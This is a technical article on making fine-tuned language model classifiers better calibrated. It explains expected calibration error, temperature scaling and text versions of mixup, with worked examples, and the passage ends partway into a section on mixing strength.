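# Mixup and manifold regularization for calibrated fine-tuning of pretrained language models

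## What calibration means for a fine-tuned classifier, and the temperature baseline

Mixup and manifold regularization train a classifier on artificial examples as well as real ones. Mixup makes an artificial example by averaging two real examples and their labels. Manifold regularization places artificial examples inside or outside the region of a model's internal space where real data lie. Researchers first used mixup mostly to classify images more accurately, and later tried it on language models to improve calibration, which is how closely the probability a model reports matches how often it is right. Calibration matters wherever people act on that probability, for instance by passing doubtful cases to a human. Temperature scaling is a much simpler method that corrects a trained model's probabilities with a single number.

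### From a text to a confidence

A pretrained language model has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of labeled examples for one task. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) describes a typical set-up with the 395-million-parameter ModernBERT-large, an encoder, which turns text into vectors rather than generating text. The encoder condenses the text into one vector, and an added layer maps that vector to five scores, one for each sentiment class. Training adjusts the encoder and the new layer together over three passes through the data.

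The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.867.

Training minimises the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This loss never quite reaches zero, so a model that already classifies its training texts correctly can still lower it by spreading the logits further apart, which raises that probability from 0.95 to 0.99 and then 0.999. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers this as an explanation of overconfidence. In one of the paper's image networks, the log loss on test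 images rose late in training while the test error still fell from 29% to 27%, which means the probability estimates got worse even as the network chose the correct class more often.

### Measuring the gap

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by a condition that must hold at every confidence level p:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

Of the predictions made at 80% confidence, then, 80% are right. No finite test set holds enough predictions at exactly 80% to check this, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

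ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Take a made-up classifier with ten topics, 100 test texts and three bins:

| Confidence bin | Texts | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
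| 0.67 to 1 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points. The classifier's mean confidence is 76.5% and its accuracy is 67%, a difference of 9.5 points. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so the lowest bin's underconfidence adds to the total instead of offsetting the overconfidence in the other two bins.

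ECE should be reported with accuracy, because a low ECE does not make a classifier useful. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes and always reports 10% confidence has an ECE of zero. The definition of ECE also varies between papers. Some researchers use 10 bins and others 15, and the class-wise version in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) evaluates the probability of every class instead of only the predicted one. Small differences between ECE values from different papers therefore mean little.

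### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares BERT with a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts sorted by topic. Both models were trained on the first 15 topics, with about 7,000 texts. BERT was more accurate (87.4% versus 83.9%), but its ECE was also higher (9.5 points versus 4.0). The paper attributes this to BERT's size, because a model that large can easily overfit a few thousand labels. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison is stronger evidence that BERT is overconfident than that its size is the cause.

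The problem persists in models newer than BERT. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a classifier built on ModernBERT-large with between 143 and 2,818 examples. ECE was between 4.1 and 9.6 points at every size. Their most informative run kept the smallest set of 143 examples but raised the number of training updates from 12 to 160, the number used for the full set. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which is within the noise, while ECE rose from 6.7 to 20.6 points. This was a single run on synthetic data, but it isolates repeated training on few examples as a source of miscalibration, which the comparison with BERT could not do.

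In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) found a similar pattern with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. After full fine-tuning, ECE exceeded 10 points on each of the three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. It was 3.5 points on a task with 67,000 examples and 7.2 points on one with 105,000.

Larger generative models show a related effect after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE, calculated over all four answer options, by 13.1 points across six open models. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, mostly found the same, though one model, Mistral-7B,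 became slightly better calibrated on one of their two benchmarks. Instruction tuning differs from fitting a classifier to labels, so these results are supporting evidence at most.

Overconfidence is common after fine-tuning on little data, but there are exceptions, so it is worth measuring each time. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), fully fine-tuned RoBERTa had an ECE of only 1.8 points on SNLI, a very large dataset of sentence pairs. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the ECE was about 15 points. The LoRA model was probably underconfident, since its average confidence was only 0.76 to 0.80. Model size alone does not determine calibration either. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models with six or more layers had an ECE of about 3 points, while a four-layer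 model had 16.5.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so confidence falls from 0.867 to 0.665 and the predicted class stays the same.

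To choose T, one runs the finished model on labelled texts that it did not train on and picks the value with the lowest log loss. Suppose a two-class model gives each of 100 such texts logits of 3 and 0, a confidence of 0.953, and 80 of its predictions are right. The average log loss is 0.65 at T = 1. It reaches its minimum of 0.50 when confidence equals 0.80, which requires 3/T = ln 4, or T ≈ 2.16. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) reports a similar value, T = 2.15, for a ModernBERT-large model that detects AI-written text, which would lower a score of 0.99 to 0.89.

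T is easy to fit because the loss is convex in 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the held-out set contains at least one error, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. If the set contains no errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and fitting T makes the model more confident. This rules out fitting T on the training texts, which a fine-tuned model may classify almost perfectly, and makes very small held-out sets risky. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1 as a safeguard. Khan and Misri's training program already refits temperatures on a held-back tenth of the examples, but at the smallest size that tenth is 14 texts, which may help explain why an ECE of 20.6 points remained.

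Given enough held-out data, temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error with a single parameter. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on a small set of science questions called ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 26.1 to 4.6 points and left accuracy unchanged at 64.9%. In the same study, it barely helped the newer Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems, where ECE fell only from 8.96 to 8.94. More flexible corrections can do worse than a single parameter. Guo and colleagues applied a full matrix of weights to the logits of an image network with 100 classes. The matrix had about ten thousand parameters and overfitted the held-out set, raising ECE from 16.5 to 25.5 points, whereas temperature scaling lowered the same network's ECE to 1.3.

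Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which cannot change which logit is largest, so it never corrects a wrong prediction. Mattei and Loureiro show that it is the only linear correction of the logits with this property. It also applies the same T to every input. In the two-class example, a text with logits of 1 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and T = 2.16 lowers it to 0.61 whether or not such texts were overconfident. With two classes, temperature scaling also keeps the ranking of texts by confidence, so a mistake among the most confident predictions stays there.

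A training method that changes the network itself could in principle do better on each of these points. Testing this for mixup requires comparing the mixup model with an ordinary model that has been temperature-scaled, because an improvement over an unscaled model may be no greater than fitting T would provide. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) studies models before and after temperature scaling because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences in calibration.

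### Unfamiliar input

A held-out set normally resembles the training data, but a deployed classifier often receives text that does not. How confident the classifier should be depends on how that text differs.

Out-of-domain input comes from a new source, but the training labels still apply. For example, a classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative may be given reviews of kitchen appliances. If its accuracy drops from 92% to 80%, its confidence should also drop to about 80%. How much calibration worsens varies widely. For encoders that classify emotions, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.6 to 5.8 points in domain and 5.7 to 6.5 out of domain. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions and tested it on law questions, ECE rose from 9.8 to 35.2 points, and it was still 22.7 points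 after temperature scaling.

An unseen-class input belongs to none of the training classes, so every label the classifier can assign is wrong. The ideal output is uniform, with probability 1/K on each of the K classes. Kong and colleagues tested their 15-topic BERT classifier on posts from the five topics they had left out. Its confidence was often high, when ideally it would have been about 6.7%, the lowest a softmax over 15 classes can produce.

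A perturbed input is a text altered by typos, word swaps, paraphrasing or a deliberate attack, with its correct label unchanged. Confidence should match accuracy on these texts too. If typos cut accuracy from 90% to 70%, confidence should also fall to 70%. If paraphrasing doesn't affect accuracy, confidence shouldn't change.

Papers often use the term "out-of-distribution" for several of these cases. Kong and colleagues use it for unseen classes, while Lin and colleagues use it for new exam subjects where one of the options is still correct. The difference matters because training a model to give a uniform output on every unfamiliar text is right for unseen classes, but makes the model underconfident on a kitchen review that it classifies correctly.

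### Mixup and vicinal risk

Temperature scaling leaves the trained network as it is, whereas mixup changes the examples from which the network learns. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, who studied its effect on calibration, give the rule for two randomly chosen examples i and j:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here x is the input in numerical form and y is the label, written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If λ (lambda, the mixing ratio) is 0.7 and the examples are about sport and politics, the new label is 0.7 sport and 0.3 politics, which is called a soft label. The 70/30 split is an unchecked assumption about the right label for the mixed input.

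Training draws a new λ at each step from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. When α (alpha, the mixing strength) is 1, every value of λ is equally likely. Smaller values of α push λ toward 0 or 1, so most mixtures are almost copies of one example, and larger values bring λ closer to one half. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) notes that as α approaches 0, λ becomes either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and mixup becomes ordinary training. The choice of α also affects how confident the finished model is.

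The theory behind the rule starts from what ordinary training leaves out. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, minimises the average loss over the n examples:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model. Its output between the examples does not enter this average at all. In the terms of *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), the distribution on which the model trains has zero support there. Vicinal risk minimization replaces each example with a distribution over its neighbourhood, samples new points from it and averages the loss over those.

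The user has to define the neighbourhood, and *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) compares two ways to do it. Adding Gaussian noise moves the input slightly and keeps the label, on the assumption that nearby points share a class. Mixup moves the input toward another training example and changes the label along the way. The original paper, *mixup* (2017), says this encourages the model to behave linearly between training examples, so that its probabilities shift gradually from one class to the other.

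The rule needs inputs that can be averaged, such as pixels. Words can't be averaged, so for text x has to be a vector inside the model. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives this hidden-state version in the same notation. The network first encodes both examples and then mixes the results as ẑ = λf(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)f(xⱼ), where f now stands for the encoding layers alone.

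## Choosing what to interpolate: why text is harder to mix than images

A digital photograph is a grid of brightness values, and the average of two brightness values is another brightness value. Mixing 70% of a cat photo with 30% of a dog photo gives a faint double exposure with both animals still visible. Images in a dataset are usually stored at the same size, so every pixel in one has a counterpart in another. Words can't be averaged this way, and sentences vary in length, so researchers have to decide at which stage between the raw words and the final prediction to mix two examples.

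### Why two sentences have no average

Two short film reviews from *TreeMix* (Zhang, Yang and Yang, 2022) illustrate the problem. The negative one reads "They will find little interest in this poor film" and the positive one "It comes as a touching love story".

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with an ID number. The numbers carry no meaning, so if "poor" were number 3,000 and "touching" number 5,000, their average of 4,000 would belong to some unrelated word. *The Art of Mixology* (2026), which uses mixup to protect private training data, gives this as the reason existing methods mix vectors inside the model instead.

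The reviews also differ in length (nine words and seven), so the last two words of the negative review have nothing to mix with. Words that share a position play different roles, as with the fifth word, which is "interest" in one review and "touching" in the other. Photographs don't line up either, and a cat's ear may land on a dog's paw. But the ear covers hundreds of pixels and stays visible after blending, whereas a word has only one position.

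Labels are also harder to mix in text. Mixup splits the label in the same ratio as the input, but a single "not" can reverse a sentence's label, so a word's share of the sentence is a poor guide to how much it affects the meaning. Even without mixup, fine-tuned models do poorly on text that combines classes. Zhang and colleagues joined half of a positive review to half of a negative one to make "This film is good and I do not like it", and a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews assigned 99% probability to a single class.

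In some tasks, the label describes the relation between two texts. In natural language inference, for example, the label is whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Yoon, Kim and Park (2021), in *SSMix*, give an example of mixing two such pairs. In the first, "Fun for only children" contradicts "Fun for adults and children". In the second, "Problems in data synthesis" implies "Issues in data synthesis". Their method replaces one word in each sentence of the first pair with a word from the corresponding sentence of the second, producing "Problems for only children" and "Fun for issues and children". "Problems" and "issues" no longer occupy matching positions, and neither new sentence implies the other. The mixed label still gives about a fifth of its weight to implication, because two of the nine words come from the second pair.

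Mixing words can also destroy a sentence's grammar. Zhang and colleagues left out CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English, because swapping phrases would ruin the grammar that the labels describe.

### Manifold intrusion

A mixed example can also fall on the data manifold, the region of the input or representation space that real examples occupy. If the true label at that point differs from the mixture's soft label, the result is manifold intrusion, a term Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) introduced in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*.

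Suppose an encoder places every review on a plane, with negative reviews around (0, 0), neutral ones around (2, 0) and positive ones around (4, 0). Mixing a negative and a positive review with λ = 0.5 gives

0.5 · (0, 0) + 0.5 · (4, 0) = (2, 0)

with the label half negative, half positive. But a real review at (2, 0) is neutral. The network can give only one output at any point, so it can't fit both. If the two training examples occur equally often, the output with the lowest average log loss is the average of their labels: 50% neutral, 25% negative and 25% positive. The model would still classify the neutral review correctly, but with a confidence of 50% when it should be close to 100%. In this example, intrusion makes the model underconfident.

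The damage depends on where the classes lie and on the mixing ratio. If the neutral reviews were around (2, 3), there would be no reviews near the same mixture for its label to conflict with. With λ = 0.9, the mixture would be at (0.4, 0), close to the negative reviews, and its label would be 90% negative.

Guo, Mao and Zhang prove the general version. Every real example has exactly one label, while a mixture of two differently labelled examples has a split label. If the mixture is also a real example, no function can give it both the single label and the split one. They illustrate this with handwritten digits, where a 1 laid over a 5 looks much like an 8.

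Their experiments on images suggest that the problem occurs in practice. With a fifth of the training data from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ordinary mixup raised the error rate from 28.5% to 29.4%. Their own method, AdaMixUp, which learns mixing ratios with the help of a second network trained to tell mixed images from real ones, lowered the error to 26.7%. On the full dataset, removing that second network raised AdaMixUp's error from 21.0% to 24.8%. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not count how many mixtures coincided with real images.

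Mixtures can also conflict with each other. In the example above, reviews at (2, −2) and (2, 2) have the same midpoint as those at (0, 0) and (4, 0), but the two pairs may have quite different labels. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) addresses both kinds of conflict by giving less weight to mixtures of examples that lie far apart.

### Mixing word embeddings

The earliest point at which a text consists of numbers that one can sensibly average is the embedding layer, which replaces each token with a vector. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*, call mixing at this point wordMixup. They add zero vectors to the end of the shorter sentence until both have the same length, and then average position by position:

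B̃ₜ = λBₜⁱ + (1 − λ)Bₜʲ

Here Bₜⁱ is the vector of word t in sentence i. With λ = 0.7 and the negative review as sentence i, position 1 becomes 70% "They" and 30% "It", and position 5 becomes 70% "interest" and 30% "touching". The positive review has no words at positions 8 and 9, so "poor" and "film" mix with zeros, which shrinks their vectors to 70% of their length without changing their direction. The label is 70% negative and 30% positive, even though "poor", the clearest sign of a negative review, isn't mixed with any word from the positive review.

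Averaging shrinks vectors even without padding. Two unrelated word vectors of length 1 are roughly at right angles, so their even average has a length of about 0.71. EMix, a variant described in Jin and colleagues' survey, divides the mixed vector by √(λ² + (1 − λ)²) to restore the length. It also adjusts λ when the values in one text's vectors vary more widely than those in the other's.

The operation adds almost no computation, because it is one weighted sum before the network runs. Guo, Mao and Zhang tested it on two older kinds of network, convolutional networks and LSTMs, with ten runs per setting. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, the LSTM's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 90.5%. The method did less well when they froze the embeddings during training, possibly because the network could no longer move its word vectors until averages of them became useful. With frozen random embeddings,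 a convolutional network's accuracy on SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, fell from 80.4% to 77.5%.

Pretrained transformers may ignore the lower-weighted words in a blend. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, gave language models a single vector that blended three words with different typical colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", in proportions of 50%, 25% and 25%. When asked for the colour in this example, the models should answer red half the time. Averaged over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, they put 99.5% of the probability on the colour of the 50% word.

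Backour also measured how well the network preserves a blend's proportions, on a scale from 1 (fully preserved) to 0 (the network has switched entirely to the majority word). Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.82 after one layer and 0.33 at the end. Copies with random weights averaged 0.73 at the end, so most of the loss comes from training. The loss also grows with model size, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored only 0.13.

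These were generative models that had never trained on blends, and mixup training could teach a network to respond to them. But if a pretrained classifier initially treats the 70/30 blend of two reviews as the negative review, the mixed example is effectively that review with a softened label, and embedding mixup would affect confidence mostly through the label.

### Mixing inside the encoder

*MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020) moved the mixing deeper into the network. Its method, TMix, runs both texts separately through the lower layers of BERT, mixes the results at layer m with the same weighted average, and sends only the mixture through the layers above. For each batch, TMix picks m at random from layers 7, 9 and 12 of BERT's 12. A classifier then averages the output vectors over all positions and predicts the mixed label.

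By layer 7, each position has absorbed information from the rest of its sentence. The vector at "film" can reflect the word "poor", so it matters less which word of the other review it is mixed with. The length problem remains because each text still has one vector per token. Chen and colleagues cut texts off after 256 tokens, and the shorter text of a pair needs padding. The extra computation is modest because the layers up to m process two texts for each mixture and the layers above m process only one. Yoon and colleagues found TMix slightly slower to train than embedding mixup.

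The choice of layer made a considerable difference when labels were very scarce. Chen and colleagues trained on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, with ten labelled articles per topic:

| Layers for mixing | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 69.5% | – |
| 0 to 2 | 69.3% | −0.2 |
| 3 and 4 | 70.4% | +0.9 |
| 6, 7 and 9 | 71.9% | +2.4 |
| 7, 9 and 12 | 74.1% | +4.6 |
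| All of 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 | 71.6% | +2.1 |

Mixing near the input (layer 0 is the embedding layer) did not improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with earlier research on BERT, which found that lower layers encode surface features such as sentence length, while higher layers encode syntax and meaning. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the model was trained on only 40 articles. TMix's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrank with more data, from 4.6 points at ten articles per topic to 0.2 points at 2,500.

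### Mixing the sentence vector

The problems of length and word order disappear once the model has condensed each text into one vector of fixed size. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019) tried mixing these vectors under the name senMixup, and *Mixup-Transformer* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT. In the film review example, the model turns each review into a vector as usual, then passes 0.7 times the negative review's vector plus 0.3 times the positive review's vector to the classification layer. Compared with ordinary training, this adds only one weighted sum and one more pass through that small layer.

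Sun and colleagues used a fixed λ of 0.5 and applied mixup only in the second half of training, so that the vectors would be good before mixing began. Across eight tasks and two sizes of BERT, 14 of the 16 scores improved, by about one point on average. The largest gain was 3.6 points on RTE, an inference dataset with only about 300 validation examples, so the gain amounts to about ten answers. Because the method doesn't change the words, it also works on CoLA, the grammar task that phrase-swapping would ruin. The correlation with human judgements on CoLA rose by 1.7 points for the smaller BERT and 2.7 for the larger.

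An interpolated vector may not correspond to any text. There are finitely many texts of limited length but infinitely many points on the line between two vectors, so almost none of those points is the exact encoding of a sentence. Many may not even be close to one, because fine-tuning pulls the vectors of each class together and tends to leave a gap between the classes. Chen and colleagues defend hidden-layer mixing by citing earlier work in which interpolated vectors decoded into sentences with a mixed meaning. However, that work used a model trained to turn vectors back into sentences, and a BERT classifier has no such training.

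The fact that mixed vectors don't correspond to real texts matters less for calibration than one might expect, because they influence predictions on real texts through the classification layer they share. If that layer is linear, as it usually is, the logits of a mixed vector are the same weighted average of the two texts' logits. Backour points out that the softmax then produces a weighted geometric mean of the two texts' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, rather than the arithmetic mean used to mix the labels.

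Suppose the classifier is 99.9% sure of the right class for both film reviews. Its logits for the correct and the wrong class then differ by 6.9. At λ = 0.7 the difference for the mixture is 0.7 × 6.9 − 0.3 × 6.9 = 2.8, so the classifier outputs 94% negative, but the label is 70%. To output exactly 70%, the difference for the mixture would have to be ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which requires a difference of 0.85/0.4 = 2.1 for each real review, or 89% confidence. So training on a point that matches no sentence still pushes the classifier to be less confident about real ones. This calculation doesn't show whether 89% is well calibrated, because that depends on how often the classifier is right.

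The same arithmetic is a reason to question fixing λ at 0.5. In this simple two-class case, an even mixture puts no limit on confidence, because the logits of two opposite reviews cancel out and the mixture gets the required 50% whether the classifier is 60% or 99.9% sure of each review. Sun and colleagues found that the value of λ made little difference, but they compared task scores, not confidence.

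The connection is looser with TMix because several nonlinear layers lie above the mixing point. In principle, these layers can learn to output 70% for the mixture and 99.9% for the real reviews, so the effect of the mixing location on ECE has to be measured.

Points that no real text occupies even have an advantage, since they can't contradict a real label. Guo, Mao and Zhang see mixup as a way of constraining the model outside the data manifold. However, mixtures made in a hidden layer may not stay outside it. When they moved AdaMixUp to the last hidden layer of an image network, the second network was much worse at separating mixed from real examples, and the error rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 21.0% to 22.2%. Kong and colleagues' calibration method gives more control over where the artificial points go by using gradients to place them.

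### Swapping real words

Two methods build the mixed example from actual words instead of averaging. Yoon and colleagues replace the least salient span of one text with the most salient span of the same length from the other. A token's saliency is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding, which measures how strongly a small change to that embedding would affect the loss. By default, the span is a tenth of the text, with a minimum of one token.

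Zhang and colleagues show that this can turn the film reviews into "They will find little interest in love poor film", where "love" has replaced "this". One word in nine comes from the positive review, so the label is about 11% positive. (The formula in *SSMix* assigns the weights this way, but its pseudocode reverses them, so a reimplementation should follow the formula.) The two spans have equal length, so the text stays the same length and needs no padding. Computing saliency takes an additional forward and backward pass, which roughly doubles the training time compared with other kinds of mixup.

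TreeMix swaps whole phrases. A parser, a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, first divides each review into phrases. The method then picks one phrase from each review at random, usually between 10% and 30% of the sentence's length, and puts one in the place of the other. The phrases can differ in length, so the label follows the share of words in the finished sentence:

weight of the first label = (l − r) / (l − r + s)

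where l is the length of the first sentence, r the number of words removed and s the number inserted. For the film reviews Zhang and colleagues give the result "They will find little interest in this touching love story". Two of the nine words have gone and three have come in, so the weight of the negative label is (9 − 2) / (9 − 2 + 3) = 0.7. The main cost is parsing the training set and training on the additional sentences, of which the researchers generated two to five times as many as in the original data.

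The new sentence is good English, and a person would readily call it negative because finding little interest in a love story is a criticism. But the model is trained to treat it as 30% positive. This is a clear case of manifold intrusion, since the mixture is a valid review whose true label conflicts with its soft label. The output of *SSMix* is too garbled to pass for a real review, so it is less likely to contradict one. When labels come from word counts, readable mixtures are therefore riskier than unreadable ones.

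A language model can also write the blended text itself. In *LM-mixup*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to merge several poor training examples on the same topic into a single good one. In their training set of about 145,000 examples, each good text comes with 2 to 20 versions that another model had deliberately made worse. The model first learned to reproduce the good texts and was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the output's quality, format and similarity in meaning to the good text.

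Despite its name, this method does not interpolate, and it uses no mixing ratio or soft label. The inputs share a topic instead of coming from different classes, and the result is an ordinary instruction with an ordinary answer, so it does not directly train a model to be less confident. Deng and colleagues wanted to make low-quality data usable. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, part original and part rewritten, matched or beat fine-tuning on the full 300,000.

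### What the accuracy results leave open

The main papers on embedding, hidden-layer, sentence-vector and span mixing all judged their methods by accuracy, or by correlation where the task called for it. None of them reported ECE. Two of them did compare several mixing locations on BERT, and their results disagree in an informative way. TREC-fine is a version of TREC with 47 question types:

| Method | TREC-fine, Yoon and colleagues | TREC-fine, Zhang and colleagues | RTE, Yoon and colleagues | RTE, Zhang and colleagues |
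|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 86.7% | 92.4% | 65.6% | 68.2% |
| Word embeddings | 90.0% | 92.3% | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Hidden layer (TMix) | 90.2% | 92.7% | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| Salient spans (SSMix) | 90.2% | 92.8% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| Phrases (TreeMix) | – | 93.2% | – | 70.6% |

Yoon and colleagues found that all three kinds of mixup they tested added more than three points on TREC-fine. Zhang and colleagues started from a much stronger baseline, and the same methods added less than half a point or nothing. The training procedure probably explains part of this difference. Yoon and colleagues trained for three epochs without mixup, continued for five more with it, and reported the better of the two results, so their reported scores would rarely show mixup doing harm. On RTE, the standard deviation of Yoon and colleagues' scores across random seeds was as high as 3.9 points, so those scores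 can't be used to rank the methods.

Much of the accuracy gain also seems to depend little on mixed labels. As a control, Yoon and colleagues replaced random words with a placeholder and left the label unchanged. Accuracy on TREC-fine rose to 89.2%, a gain about 70% as large as their full method's. Zhang and colleagues swapped phrases only between sentences of the same class, so that the label never became soft, and still achieved about 85% of TreeMix's improvement on both SST-2 and RTE. More varied inputs seem to be enough for most of the accuracy gain, whereas soft labels directly train a model to be less confident. The most accurate method may therefore not be the best calibrated.

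These papers' plots of log loss are their closest evidence about calibration. Guo, Mao and Zhang found that a convolutional network's training loss on film reviews soon fell to zero without mixup but stayed well above zero with it. This is expected, since no model can reach zero loss on a soft label. Chen and colleagues' plots are more useful because they track loss on held-out texts, for models trained with 200 labelled examples per class. This loss rose sharply after about ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, but stayed lower and steadier with TMix. Rising held-out loss is a typical sign of growing overconfidence, so TMix may well have improved calibration here. But log loss also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes, and Chen and colleagues did not compare TMix with a temperature-scaled baseline.

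## Setting the mixing strength: what soft labels do to confidence

Soft labels make a model less confident, and the mixing strength α controls by how much. The larger of the two mixing weights averages 94% at α = 0.1, 84% at α = 0.4 and 75% at α = 1. Whether lower confidence helps depends on how overconfident the model would have been without mixup. Most research on this question used images, but the arguments are about labels and logits, which text classifiers also have.

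### Early results on images

Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to study mixup's effect on calibration. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared mixup with label smoothing, which leaves the images unchanged and moves a fixed share of every label (here 10%) to the other classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
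|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 95.1% | 2.3 | 78.3% | 4.9 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 1.9 | 79.6% | 3.5 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0 | 79.5% | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 8.9 | 79.1% | 6.6 |

In experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues, raising α to 1 barely changed accuracy but made ECE far worse than with no mixup. The network became underconfident. On CIFAR-10 it was right 96% of the time, but an ECE of 10 points puts its average confidence at about 86%. Across the experiments, ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4. Overconfidence kept falling as α rose, so choosing α by a measure that counts only overconfidence would always lead to the largest value. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the underconfidence partly to manifold intrusion.

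One experiment tested whether the mixed images or the mixed labels were responsible for the improvement. Images were mixed as before, but each mixture received a hard label, that of the image with the larger share, so a 70/30 mixture of a cat and a dog counted as 100% cat. The calibration benefit was not comparable to that of full mixup. The log loss explains why. With a hard label, more confidence in the labeled class always lowers the loss, but with a 70/30 label the loss is lowest at 70% confidence (0.61) and has more than doubled by 99% (1.39). The calibration error of the mixup models also did not rise over 1,000 epochs of training.

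After the same 200 epochs, hidden-state mixup had a higher ECE than input mixup in three of four comparisons and an equal ECE in the other. The largest difference was on CIFAR-100, where ECE was 22 points with hidden-state mixup and 4.7 with input mixup. Ten times as much training removed most of this difference, but hidden-state mixup was then clearly better in only one of the four comparisons. Results from pixel mixing therefore may not carry over to text, where averaging the input is impossible.

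The same paper includes a small test on text. A convolutional network with pretrained word vectors learned to classify film reviews and questions from three datasets, with mixup applied to the word embeddings. Mixup lowered both ECE and overconfidence on all three. The researchers deliberately avoided the larger language models of the time, so the test provides little evidence about fine-tuning.

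They left temperature scaling out of these comparisons because they expected it to calibrate familiar data well. They did include it in a test with unseen classes, which measured how often a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. Mixup scored 83%, ordinary training 81% and temperature scaling only 56%. The 56% is surprisingly low, since dividing all logits by one number usually changes the ranking of inputs only slightly. The temperature-scaled network was still less confident than the mixup network on the unfamiliar images, as it should be.

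### Mixup as a temperature fixed in advance

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a vector x of p numbers, and its class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The examples of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, centred on θ for one class and −θ for the other, with variance 1 in every direction. The classifier does not know θ, so it estimates it from n labelled examples:

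w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

It predicts the sign of w·x, and its probability for class +1 is

P(y = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2w·x))

The quantity 2w·x therefore plays the part of the difference between two logits.

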